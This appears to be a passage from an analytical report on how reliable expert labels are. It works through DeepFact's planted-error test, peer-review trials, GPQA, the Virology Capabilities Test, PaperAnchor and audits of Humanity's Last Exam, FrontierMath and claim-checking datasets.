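The mix of true and false claims raises a much bigger doubt. About 84% of the known-answer items contained a planted error, while 27% of the other claims in the test set were unsupported. A person who marked every known-answer item as unsupported, without reading any of them, would have scored 84%, well above the specialists. Someone who marked everything as supported would have scored 16% on those items but 73% on the other claims.

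People who accept a claim unless they find something wrong with it will therefore tend to do badly on this test, though that is a natural way to read a mostly sound report. Separate results for true and false items would be useful, but Huang and colleagues pool the two in their figures for each round and in their breakdown of how verdicts changed during the first audit.

The totals still limit how many of the 120 planted errors the specialists could have caught. If they passed all 23 true items, their other 64 correct verdicts were planted errors they caught, or 53% of the 120. If they wrongly faulted all 23, they caught 87 planted errors, or 72.5%. The experiment's firmest result is therefore that specialists missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 errors planted in reports on their own subject, or about 28% to 47%.

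The totals say almost nothing about how often the specialists passed true claims, and that matters more for ordinary claims, most of which are true. Let *s* be the share of true claims that specialists pass and *c* the share of errors they catch. The 87 correct verdicts require that

23*s* + 120*c* = 87

and accuracy on claims of which 27% are unsupported is 0.73*s* + 0.27*c*. The table below is an illustration based on these two formulas and does not come from the study. It assumes that specialists treat ordinary true claims like the 23 true items, and natural errors like planted ones.

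| True claims passed (assumed) | Planted errors caught | Accuracy when 27% of claims are unsupported | Share of "unsupported" verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 53% | 87% | 0% |
| 95% | 54% | 84% | 20% |
| 85% | 56% | 77% | 42% |
| 70% | 59% | 67% | 58% |
| 50% | 63% | 53% | 68% |

Every row gives 60.8% accuracy on the known-answer items. On the ordinary mix of claims, specialists who pass 95% of true claims would be about 84% accurate, while those who pass 70% would be about 67% accurate. More than half of the claims that the latter group marked as unsupported would in fact be supported.

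Both cases are plausible. The 23 true items had narrow, cited content, so a careful specialist could probably confirm nearly all of them. Ordinary true claims are often broader, with more parts that a specialist could wrongly fault, so their pass rate may well be lower.

Publishing the split would be of limited help, because there are only 23 items. Even if the specialists had passed 22 of them, the usual 95% confidence interval for their pass rate would run from about 78% to nearly 100%.

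The 27% is uncertain. It comes from the labels after the last round, which count a false claim as supported if neither the specialists nor the AI agents noticed it, so it may be too low. But the researchers deliberately sampled risky claims, so a random sentence from the same reports is probably less likely to be unsupported. Systems from 2025 wrote the reports, and newer systems may make fewer mistakes. If only 10% of claims were unsupported, specialists who pass 95% of true claims would be about 91% accurate, yet they would still miss nearly half of the errors.

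By the earlier formula for independent errors, a true ten-point gap between two verifiers shrinks to about three points when labels are 67% accurate and to about seven when they are 84% accurate. Specialists in the 95% row wrongly pass about 12% of all claims and wrongly fault fewer than 4%. If their labels were used as the gold standard, verifiers would lose points mainly for catching real errors that the specialists had missed.

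The mix also makes it unfair to compare the specialists' 60.8% with the 83.4% that Huang and colleagues report for their best-known configuration of the DeepFact verifier, built on GPT-4.1. The verifier's score covers all 621 claims in the test set, of which planted errors make up about a fifth, and the labels are the ones that specialists had revised after seeing evidence from AI agents, including this verifier. A fairer comparison uses the same 143 items for both. On those, the first AI agent to challenge the specialists, a general-purpose system also built on GPT-4.1, was right on 104, or 73%. That is 12 points above the specialists, compared with a gap of 23 points between the headline scores, though an agent gains a good deal on these items simply by being more suspicious.

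### Planted errors and natural ones

The table is also based on the assumption that natural errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. Huang and colleagues published enough examples of natural errors to show why this assumption is hard to judge.

Some of them look just like planted errors. An AI-written report on language learning stated that hope and enjoyment correlated with higher engagement, at 0.798, while anxiety reduced participation. The study had found that correlation, but it treated the students' emotions as a single quantity, without separating positive from negative ones. A specialist who opened the paper could see the problem, much as with the altered Duolingo sentence.

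Some claims take more work to check. A report on construction scheduling said that the most promising approach for changeable conditions was reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. No single source refutes this, so the specialist read recent surveys of the field, found few direct comparisons between the competing methods, and labeled the claim *inconclusive*. In an example checked in-house, a report said that some researchers propose training special models to grade long texts. The cited paper said that an earlier team had proposed one. The annotator read the earlier team's paper and found that the team had used existing language models as judges, without training any. The DeepFact verifier checked only the cited paper and accepted the claim.

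Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones because each contradicts something definite, such as a number or an author's name, that a specialist can check in the right source. When nothing supports a claim, the specialist has to search widely and decide when to give up. But planted errors may also be harder to catch, because the researchers designed them to be subtle and put them into otherwise credible sentences. Some natural errors, such as invented studies and citations to unrelated pages, can often be exposed by following the link.

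The share of natural errors that specialists catch has only a modest effect on their overall accuracy. Suppose they pass 95% of true claims. If they catch 70% of natural errors, they are about 88% accurate on the ordinary mix of true and false claims, and if they catch only 40%, they are about 80% accurate. Reducing the pass rate from 95% to 70% lowers accuracy by more than twice as much. The study measured the catch rate with 120 items and the pass rate with 23, so it has less evidence on the pass rate, which has the larger effect on the accuracy of ordinary labels.

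For other purposes, the catch rate matters most. A hospital or journal that employs a specialist to find errors in a report cares little about how many true sentences the specialist approves. Missing a quarter to a half of the errors is a poor result for that job, even if the specialist's labels are 84% accurate overall.

### Five specialists and 15 reports

The 95% confidence interval around 60.8% runs from about 53% to 69% if the 143 items are treated as independent. The true uncertainty is greater because claims from the same report share a subject, a specialist and the system that wrote the report. For this reason, Huang and colleagues resample whole reports when they test whether accuracy improved between later rounds. This method accounts for differences between reports, but it can't show how another five specialists would have done.

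Each specialist judged an average of about 29 known-answer items, so one person could shift the result considerably. The pooled accuracy of 60.8% doesn't show how much the five specialists differed. It could come from four who were right on 68.5% of their items and a fifth who was right on only 30%, which would be a reason to screen annotators better. It could also come from five scores near 60%, which would suggest that the problem is the task itself.

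Three of the five fields are branches of engineering, and the other two are education and public health. The study included no historians, lawyers or practising doctors. Claims are also easier to settle in some fields than in others. For example, a registry lists clinical trials and their dates, but there is no equivalent for checking whether one scheduling method is more promising than another.

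Huang and colleagues chose students over senior researchers partly so that the annotators would know the recent literature. They give no figures for their pilot finding about faculty members and fine detail, and the main study did not give senior researchers the same test. A professor might overlook a changed percentage that a student would catch, but might also recognize immediately that the soil sentence credits the wrong paper. The result therefore applies to advanced students with recent publications, whom many AI projects can realistically hire.

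The figure may overstate how reliable expert labels usually are, because the specialists chose the reports they felt surest about. Most annotators have to take the items they are given, and in the pilot even a small mismatch between a person's specialty and the topic led to more errors. The specialists also had to cover only three reports, each answering one of their own questions.

### Why the figure is not a ceiling on expertise

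Amazon Science attributes the low score to the demands of the task and says that "the issue was not a lack of expertise". Checking one claim can require reading a long report, combining several documents and staying attentive throughout. The later rounds give this explanation some support. The same people scored 90.9% on the same items after an AI agent had shown them evidence, so they knew enough to recognise the right answer to most of the items they had missed when they saw the evidence for it.

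The experiment can't show how much their expertise helped, though, because no non-specialists checked the same claims. If engineering students from another department had also scored about 60%, that would mean a specialist's knowledge adds little to this kind of checking, whereas a score of 40% would mean it adds a lot. The pilot suggests that close familiarity with a topic helps, but it reports this only as an observation, without numbers.

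So 60.8% is the accuracy of a few people on one demanding task with mostly false claims. On known-answer items that were half true and half false, the same specialists would have scored about 75% if they accept 95% of true claims, or 64% if they accept 70%. The score also depends on the rules, since accepting the swapped citations would not have been a mistake if the specialists had only had to judge the science in each sentence and not who first reported it.

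The specialists also had to find the evidence themselves, so they could miss papers that a better search would have found. SciFact's annotators started with the abstract, so their errors could come from misreading it but not from a poor search.

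## Other tests of experts against known answers

The DeepFact specialists' score of 60.8% could be specific to five people and one strict set of rules. Other researchers have tested experts by planting errors in manuscripts, giving them exams, and comparing their hand calculations with reference answers. Experts made many mistakes in all these tests, but the scores vary so widely that a test's design probably affects the scores as much as who takes it.

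### Errors planted in journal manuscripts

Peer review is the closest older parallel to claim checking. A journal sends a manuscript to specialists, who read it on their own and report its problems. Researchers can test how much these reviewers notice by sending them a manuscript with errors added on purpose.

Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, tested whether reviewers work better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. According to the summary in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts*, they took a paper that a weekly medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses with the authors' permission, and sent it to 420 potential reviewers from the journal's database. Of these, 221 sent back a report. The median reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses, and nobody commented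 on more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring signatures made a significant difference.

Reviewers in one of the five groups received the paper in the journal's usual way and didn't know they were part of a study. They did about as well as the others, which suggests that people don't put less effort into a test than into real work. But each group produced only about 44 reports, so the trial could have missed a modest difference.

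The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, later ran a trial with more reviewers and more errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes 607 reviewers and three test papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper and that the standard deviation for the first paper was 1.9 errors. With that spread, finding anywhere from one to four major errors was fairly typical.

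The slight rise in errors found from paper to paper doesn't show that practice helps, because the reviewers who continued were better to begin with. They had found an average of 2.67 errors in the first paper, while those who dropped out after it had found 2.11.

Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns participants to its groups. More than 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

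The *BMJ* team also tried to train its reviewers. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package based on the same material, and a control group received nothing. In the trial's first report, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), the self-taught reviewers found 3.14 of the nine major errors in the second paper and the workshop group found 2.96, against 2.13 for the control group. Even the trained reviewers missed about two thirds of the errors. On the third paper, some six months later, the difference was no longer significant, because the control group had improved more, to 2.71 errors, than the trained groups, which found 3.37 and 3.18. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research, reviewed ten studies and found that training reviewers may slightly improve error detection.

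Reviewers were better at judging the papers as a whole than at finding the individual errors. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the most appropriate recommendation because the papers were so poor. Of the reviewers who stayed in the trial, 70% recommended rejecting the first paper, as did 58% of those who later dropped out. A reviewer can reach the right verdict after missing most of the errors, because one serious flaw is enough to reject a manuscript, just as one false part is enough to reject a claim under the DeepFact rules.

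But the researchers put errors in every paper they sent out, so the trial can't show how many of these reviewers would have rejected a sound one. This also makes the effect of training on recommendations hard to interpret. For the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the control group. The trained reviewers may have recognised more flaws, or they may just have become harsher.

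The share of errors found probably understates what reviewers can detect. Schroter and colleagues point out that some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to justify rejecting a paper. Reviewers were unpaid and spent a little under two hours on a review on average, according to the systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. Some searched the literature and found that the test papers came from published articles, which led them either to trust the papers more or to search harder for deliberate errors. Also, a claim checker has to give a verdict on every sentence, while a reviewer can leave a flawed passage unmentioned without declaring it correct.

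### Examinations in the expert's own field

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues introduced in November 2023, is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing would get 25% right. They wanted questions that skilled people from other fields could not answer even with half an hour or more of unrestricted web access. According to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, experts with PhDs in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, while the skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly.

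Experts outscored non-experts by 31 points on this test, a comparison the DeepFact experiment did not include. The gap is large partly because the question writers were aiming for questions that non-experts would fail. Non-experts with a search engine would probably come closer to the experts on an ordinary selection of claims.

The experts' score rises from 65% to 74% after discounting mistakes that they clearly recognised in retrospect, so about a quarter of their errors were slips. The other 26 percentage points include gaps in knowledge, reasoning errors that the experts didn't recognise, and some questions with faulty answers in the key. The 65% figure is more relevant for anyone who wants to use experts as annotators, because a label that results from a slip is still wrong, and the expert may notice the slip only after seeing the correct answer.

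A score of 65% on four-option questions also represents more knowledge than the same score on true-or-false claims. If experts guess at random whenever they don't know, they must know about 53% of the answers to score 65%. With the same knowledge, they would score about 77% on true-or-false claims, where a guess is right half the time. These figures are rough because experts can often rule out an option or two before guessing.

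Most comparisons with AI systems use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions selected for difficulty and quality. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* quotes the 65% for this subset, but LabIndex, a catalogue of AI benchmarks, lists expert accuracy as 81.3%. The higher figure may partly result from the selection, because questions that experts answer correctly are more likely to be judged good.

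When GPQA came out, the strongest GPT-4 baseline scored 39%. Models have long since overtaken the experts. By September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranking with 95.45%, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models because scores were so close to the maximum. If the experts scored 81.3% on this subset, the model's lead over them is about 14 points, and using the experts' 65% score instead would overstate it as 30 points.

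Experts did far worse on the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, an organisation that works on pandemic prevention. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Each question presents an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, with neither side knowing who the other was, and the team removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

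SecureBio then gave virologists questions matched to the areas in which they considered themselves expert. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a forum post, notes that they averaged 22.1% even with internet access. OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions in their own specialities. On a related test about human pathogens, the median biologist scored below 31% on questions matched to their expertise, according to SecureBio figures quoted in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

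The virologists' score of 22% is closer to a measure of agreement with other experts than of accuracy. The answer key for each question is what a few virologists agreed on, so an expert who prefers another solution that would also work gets no credit. SecureBio itself interprets the result as showing that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying the expert consensus. It also noticed a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the key, so the key may be wrong there.

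But a faulty key probably doesn't explain most of the shortfall. For the virologists' true accuracy to reach even 50%, at least 28% of the answers in the key would have to be wrong, and the virologists would have to be right on all of those questions. More likely, they scored low because SecureBio deliberately kept questions whose answers are hard to look up and depend on know-how people pick up in laboratories. Virologists often troubleshoot a failed experiment by asking several colleagues who have used the technique for years, which the test didn't allow.

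### Recalculating the numbers in AI-written papers

Unlike the peer review trials and the examinations, a small test in *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) involved text written by AI. Nguyen and Bagci were developing software that catches wrong numbers as an AI agent types them into a paper, and they needed to know which numbers were wrong to evaluate it.

The researchers' AI agents wrote and revised papers from the raw results of ten real research projects. The researchers randomly drew 300 of the 1,192 numbers that the agents added or changed during revision, and two Claude models independently audited them against the raw data. Both models called 13 numbers wrong and 193 right. They disagreed on nine, and at least one of them classed the remaining 85 as settings, conventions or other numbers that were not claims.

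A member of the research team, whom Nguyen and Bagci call checker A, then recalculated 122 of the numbers by hand without seeing the models' verdicts. These included all 13 agreed errors, and checker A marked six of them correct. The errors that people found were small and plausible. In one, an agent had counted 48 episodes out of 200 and written "48 points" where the difference was 24 percentage points. In another, the text referred to 14 series of data, but two were variants of series already counted.

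The six misses may not all be checker A's mistakes, because the reference verdicts came from AI models. A second team member independently recalculated 50 of the 122 numbers. When Nguyen and Bagci use the second person's verdict wherever there is one, the human checkers find ten of the 13 errors. If the models were wrong about the other three, checker A missed three of the ten real errors. If the models were right about all 13, checker A missed six of them, or 46%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 23% to 71%.

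The two people agreed on 47 of the 50 numbers they both checked, with a kappa of 0.74. Checker A alone found seven of the agreed errors, and adding the second person's verdicts raised this to ten, so all three disagreements must have been errors that checker A passed and the second person caught. In all three cases, checker A accepted descriptive entries in a results file as evidence, which the instructions did not explicitly rule out. The second person and both models did not accept them. Half of checker A's misses therefore came from an unclear rule about evidence.

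The 122 numbers included 100 that both models had labeled correct, and checker A faulted only two of these. Those two may well have been real errors, because the recalculation software also flagged them. This is useful evidence of how often a careful checker passes a true claim, which the DeepFact experiment left open. The rate is probably lower for ordinary claims, though, because a number that follows from raw data is easier to confirm than most sentences.

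As with the DeepFact specialists, checker A's accuracy depends heavily on the share of false claims. If checker A had examined the remaining numbers and found nothing wrong with those that both the models and the software had passed, the checker's verdicts would have matched the models' on about 198 of the 206 numbers on which the models agreed, or 96%, despite missing nearly half of the errors. On the mostly false DeepFact items, someone who caught errors and passed true claims at the same rates would score only about 61%.

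### Why the scores differ

The tests differ in their tasks and in how the right answers were established, so a low score can have causes other than expert error.

| Test | The expert's task | Source of the known answer | Other possible cause of a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review trials | Read a whole manuscript and report its faults | Errors planted by the researchers | The reviewer stopped early or left out a fault they had noticed |
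| GPQA | Choose one of four answers | An answer key | The question or its key is faulty |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Diagnose a failed experiment or choose the next step | Agreement among a few virologists | Another answer would also work |
| PaperAnchor | Recalculate a number from raw data | Two AI models that reached the same verdict | The models are wrong, or the rules about evidence are unclear |
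| DeepFact | Find evidence for or against a sentence | Planted errors and confirmed claims | A planted change accidentally corrected an existing mistake |

Answering an exam question is also a different skill from verifying a claim. Experts taking an exam know what they have to decide, but may need to work out the answer from their own knowledge. Claim checkers can often look up the answer, but first they have to notice which part of the sentence needs checking. A biologist who struggles with GPQA might easily confirm a percentage in a cited paper but still overlook two swapped citations. Exam scores are therefore poor estimates of how accurate the same experts' labels would be.

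Experts seem to catch more errors when they judge one statement at a time. The *BMJ* reviewers found about 30% of the major errors in whole manuscripts, whereas the DeepFact specialists caught somewhere between 53% and 72.5% of the planted errors in single sentences, and checker A caught 54% of the agreed errors. The people, fields and errors also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. But requiring a verdict on each sentence at least prevents experts from skipping one without comment.

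Knowledge of the subject also helps, since experts outscored non-experts on GPQA, but the virologists' scores show that a close match between expert and question doesn't guarantee a good result. Seniority seems to matter less. In another study summarised in the Peer Review Congress's abstracts, van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues examined how editors and authors rated 286 pairs of reviews. Reviewers aged 50 were rated a standard deviation lower than those aged 30. Academic position and having a doctorate made no detectable difference, but reviewers trained in epidemiology or statistics were rated a quarter of a standard deviation higher. These ratings measure the quality of a review rather than its accuracy, but they are consistent with Huang and colleagues' preference for PhD students over faculty members.

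The weak results of the *BMJ* workshop don't necessarily contradict the association with training in epidemiology or statistics, because a day of instruction is much less than a long education in research methods. People who choose such an education may also already be more careful readers. Clearer instructions are more practical for a project that can't retrain its experts. In the PaperAnchor check, a sentence telling checker A not to rely on descriptive entries might have prevented three of the six misses.

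## What audits of expert-labelled datasets have found

The tests described so far gave experts claims whose answers the researchers already knew. Auditors instead recheck the labels in a dataset that AI developers already use and count the ones they judge to be wrong. These labels determine real scores, but the auditors have no answer key, so an audit compares one group's fallible judgment with another's.

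Humanity's Last Exam has had more audits than most datasets. At least three groups, including its creators, have rechecked its answers, and their estimates of the share that are faulty range from about 15% to well over a quarter.

### The dispute over chemistry and biology answers

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam from 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. Specialists wrote each question and its answer, which serves as the gold label, and usually added an explanation. The makers describe every question's solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable" in a summary on Artificial Analysis' page for the exam.

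In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025) explains in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that FutureHouse used its own literature-searching agent, Crow, together with independent specialists. They found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% were "nuanced", meaning that the verdict depended on how the question was read. A model could therefore lose points for a defensible answer on as many as half of these questions.

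FutureHouse's more exact figure for the share of contradicted answers was 29%, plus or minus 3.7 points. That margin equals one standard error for a random sample of about 150 questions. If FutureHouse calculated it that way, the specialists checked about half of the set, FutureHouse extrapolated to the rest, and the usual 95% range would be roughly 22% to 36%.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* reports that FutureHouse judged the answers against published papers, which are sometimes wrong.

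The exam's makers argued in their reply that some answers rest on unpublished laboratory experience, so a literature search would not find the support for them. They also estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of questions overall, and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health.

The argument about unpublished experience is plausible, since the virologists who wrote questions for the Virology Capabilities Test drew on similar know-how. But it is hard to reconcile with the promise of easily verifiable answers. If only a few people who have run a particular experiment can confirm an answer, an outsider can't tell whether the question is hard or the answer key is wrong. The argument also can't explain everything, because the makers' own reviewers, who could use their experience, still disagreed with nearly one in five answers in these fields.

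The gap between 18% and 29% could arise because 18% is too low or because 29% is too high. Expert reviewers who accept an answer unless something looks wrong will miss faulty ones, as the DeepFact specialists did, while auditors who are too ready to find a contradiction will fault sound answers. If 18% of the answers really are wrong and an auditor catches nine tenths of them, the auditor would also have to fault about one sound answer in six to reach 29%. That rate is high but not absurd for questions this obscure. The two groups also covered slightly different questions, since the makers' figure includes health and FutureHouse left out questions with images.

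### How a filter for hard questions collects wrong answers

Ríos traces the errors to the way the makers chose their questions. Contributors submitted questions with answers, and to select for difficulty, the makers advanced only the questions that leading AI models failed. This filter can't distinguish a model that answered incorrectly from one that answered correctly but was marked wrong because the contributor's answer was wrong.

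Contributors made about 70,000 attempts to write questions that the models would fail, and about 13,000 succeeded. Suppose 3% of the attempts, or 2,100, had a wrong answer key, and all of these succeeded because no model gave the same wrong answer. They would make up 16% of the 13,000 successful questions. The answer keys would be 97% accurate across all attempts but only 84% accurate among the successful ones, without any further mistakes.

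The harder the filter is to pass, the more concentrated wrong answer keys become among the questions that pass. If every question with a wrong key passes, the share of wrong keys among those questions equals their share among all attempted questions divided by the pass rate.

| Wrong keys among all attempts | If 18.6% of attempts pass (as in the exam) | If 10% pass | If 5% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
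| 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 2% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| 3% | 16% | 30% | 60% |

So the problem gets worse as models improve. When strong models can answer nearly every sound question that specialists think of, most of the questions they still fail may be faulty. A new exam built this way with the models of late 2026 would need far more careful contributors than this one did.

The calculation is simplified. The filter rejects a question with a wrong key if a model makes the same mistake as the contributor. If only 80% of the wrong keys survived, they would be 13% of the 13,000. One question could also account for several attempts, because a contributor could reword it and try again until the models failed. Rewording probably adds to the problem, since a contributor with a wrong key tends to succeed on the first attempt and has no reason to look at the question again.

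Expert reviewers then went through the remaining questions. If they had passed every sound question and caught half of the faulty ones, the share of wrong answer keys would have fallen from 16% to about 9%. However, the dataset's makers did not require reviewers to check an answer in full, and according to The Decoder, the experts spent only a few minutes on each question.

A later clean-up may have made the dataset less reliable. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, says the makers used models with web search, apparently to find questions that a quick search could answer. They removed questions and replaced some of them from a reserve pool. A model with web search is most likely to reproduce the official answer when published sources agree with it, so removing the questions where it does so leaves a higher share of answers that published sources don't support. FutureHouse later looked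 for answers of this kind.

### A recheck of all 2,500 questions

FutureHouse checked about an eighth of the exam. In February 2026, Zhai and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, released a recheck of the whole exam. They judged each item's problem, final answer and explanation separately.

Outside specialists first gave each part of an item a yes-or-no verdict with brief notes. Several AI models then attempted each problem repeatedly, and the researchers compared the results with the official answer. In-house experts weighed both kinds of evidence and approved an item only if they found no errors in the problem or answer and no serious ambiguity. They approved 668 items without changes.

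Two independent teams of experts each proposed repairs for the items that looked faulty but fixable. They worked through the problem, then the solution, then the answer, and had to preserve what the question was meant to test. AI models generated further proposals, and in-house experts chose or combined proposals to produce the final version. This process produced 1,143 repaired items. The last 689 items stayed unresolved because the experts disagreed, or because resolving them would have required unusual assumptions, outside authorities or knowledge that the team lacked.

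The share of right answers is higher than 27% (668 of 2,500). Many of the repairs changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and an unresolved answer may still be correct.

The published scores allow a better estimate of how many repairs changed a problem or answer. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only part of the exam and, separately, on the text-only items whose problem or answer they had changed. After the repairs, GPT-5.2's score rose by 9.95 points on the first set and 38.04 on the second. Since no other problems or answers changed, the altered items must make up about 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of the text-only exam. The scores for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 give the same share to within half a percentage point. If the questions with images are similar, about 650 of the 1,143 repairs changed the problem or answer, and the other 490 or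 so only replaced an explanation.

The 26% includes some changes that corrected notation or added a missing condition, so it is not exactly the rate of wrong answer keys. In computer science, formatting errors that affect the meaning made up 94.6% of the faults in problem statements. Among faults in answers, plainly incorrect answers were the most common kind in all five subjects that the repairs covered, making up between 71.4% (chemistry) and 97.2% (biology and medicine) of the total.

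### Clear mistakes and debatable ones

One of the repaired physics questions concerns excitons. An exciton is an electron bound to the gap it left in a material, and its binding energy is the energy needed to separate the two. The error in the original solution came from confusing this energy with two related quantities, which gave a negative value for a constant that must be positive. In the corrected version, the constant is 0.5 electronvolts, and the binding energy is 2 electronvolts for the lowest state and 0.08 for the third. These values fit the standard formula for a two-dimensional material, in which the constant is divided by (*n* − ½)² for state *n*. Any physicist can redo the calculation, which leaves little room for dispute about the correction.

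One chemistry question had an error in the problem itself. The masses of three copies of a protein and three molecules of a lipid had to add up to a given total, but the original constants allowed no solution, so a model that worked through it carefully would have found only that the numbers were impossible. The corrected total is 101,553 daltons, and the lipid's mass of 1,501 daltons matches cardiolipin, a fat found in cell membranes.

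The computer science example is more debatable. To make a language model run faster, engineers can let a small "draft" model propose words, which the large "target" model accepts or rejects. The chance of acceptance is the target's probability for the word divided by the draft's, capped at 1. The question was what acceptance rate to expect in a sanity check that uses the same model as both draft and target. The official answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips use different routines for proposing and checking words, and these round numbers slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1 because the two probabilities are equal in theory.

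The original author correctly described what happens on real hardware, and the auditors correctly described the algorithm. If the question was about what an engineer would see on the screen, the old key may have been better, and it could reflect the practical knowledge that the exam's makers were defending. Zhai and colleagues chose this question as a representative example of an error, which suggests that an unknown number of the other repairs are also open to dispute.

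The experts could reach a verdict far more often in some subjects than in others. Among the 1,832 items that were not approved straight away, they judged 36.8% of the answers in mathematics and 38.2% of those in biology and medicine to be wrong, and nearly 60% in each to be right. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they confirmed fewer than 30% of the answers and left about two thirds to three quarters undecided. These percentages cover only the suspect items, so the 38.2% is not comparable with FutureHouse's 29%. A single error rate for the exam would not show that the answer keys are often wrong in some fields, while in others even a team of specialists often can't tell whether they are right.

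### What the corrections did to scores

The corrections raised the models' scores by 7.8 to 11.5 points across the whole text-only exam, and by 30 to 40 points on the altered items alone. The table shows four of the models. Its last column is calculated from the other figures, assuming that altered items are 26% of the total.

| Model | Whole exam, before and after | Altered items, before and after | Unaltered items (calculated) |
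|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% → 29.0% | 8.3% → 43.1% | 24% |

After they were repaired, the altered items were easier than the rest, slightly for Gemini and much more for Grok, which got 43% of them right compared with 24% of the others. The exam's filter would produce this difference, because it was meant to admit only questions that were too hard for the models of the time. An easy question with a wrong key could also get through, since a model's correct answer would be marked wrong, and it would still be easy after the key was corrected.

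Part of the difference probably comes from how the items were repaired and grouped. AI models helped to find the faulty items and propose repairs, so the new answer keys may lean towards answers that models tend to give. The unaltered group also still contains the 689 unresolved items, or at least the text-only ones, and wrong keys among them lower its scores. The published figures don't separate these effects.

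The models' stated confidence on the altered items had also seemed too high for their scores. Zhai and colleagues measured the mismatch between stated confidence and actual success on a scale where 0 is ideal. Correcting the keys reduced the mismatch on these items from 63 to 28 for GPT-5.2 and from 70 to 28 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so more than half of the apparent overconfidence disappeared. This gives dataset builders an easy way to decide which items to recheck, because a model that confidently contradicts the key is sometimes right, but it will miss errors that the model shares.

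The order of the seven models with published scores stayed the same. Results have differed on other datasets, and Zhai and colleagues cite MMLU-Redux, a re-annotated set of questions from the older exam MMLU (Gema and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that labelling errors can change rankings. The gaps between models did not widen either, and Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9 because the repaired questions were easy enough for both. Removing random label noise should widen the gaps, but a filter had selected these errors, so random noise describes them poorly.

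### Errors in expert-written mathematics

Mathematics is a useful comparison because, unlike in biology, a disputed label can rarely be defended on the grounds that the literature is unsettled. FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days.

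In May 2026, Epoch AI's page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but wanted people to check them before it published new scores. A month later, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported an update that addressed errors in 42% of problems and left 338 in the set.

Errors evidently remained after the human check, though the two percentages aren't strictly comparable because the later one may include non-fatal errors. These problems had definite answers, and they were written by people who could prove those answers and vetted by others with the same training. An error rate of 42% under those conditions suggests that the faults in Humanity's Last Exam aren't mainly due to murky subject matter or careless contributors. It is easy to make a small mistake in a long,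 original problem, and a colleague who doesn't solve the problem from scratch can easily miss it.

Both exams ask for worked-out answers, which leaves more room for error than a verdict on a claim.

### Re-examined claim labels

Huang and colleagues ran their DeepFact verifier on three existing datasets with labels of that simpler kind, then examined a sample of the items where its verdict differed from the label. The earlier examples of CHEK2, ADHD medication and macrophages came from this check. The counts differ sharply between datasets.

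| Dataset | Disputes examined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 30 | Blinded experts sided with the verifier in 28 |
| SciFact | 29 | In 12, the evidence did not support the label |
| Factcheck-Bench | 36 | 32 looked like label errors |

On ExpertQA, experts sided with the verifier in 93% of the disputes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 98%. They were blinded, so they had no reason to favour it. ExpertQA's labels came from specialists judging answers to questions in their own fields, so this is direct evidence that a specialist can prefer an AI system's verdict to another specialist's.

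SciFact held up better than Factcheck-Bench. In 41% of its 29 disputes between annotators and the verifier, the recorded evidence failed to support the label, though with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 59%. SciFact's annotators had an easier job because they read only one abstract per claim, and in many of the other disputes they and the verifier were probably answering different questions. The figure is also lower because the test was stricter. Readers can check whether a recorded passage supports a label, but the standard for Factcheck-Bench, "looked like a label error", depends more on their judgment.

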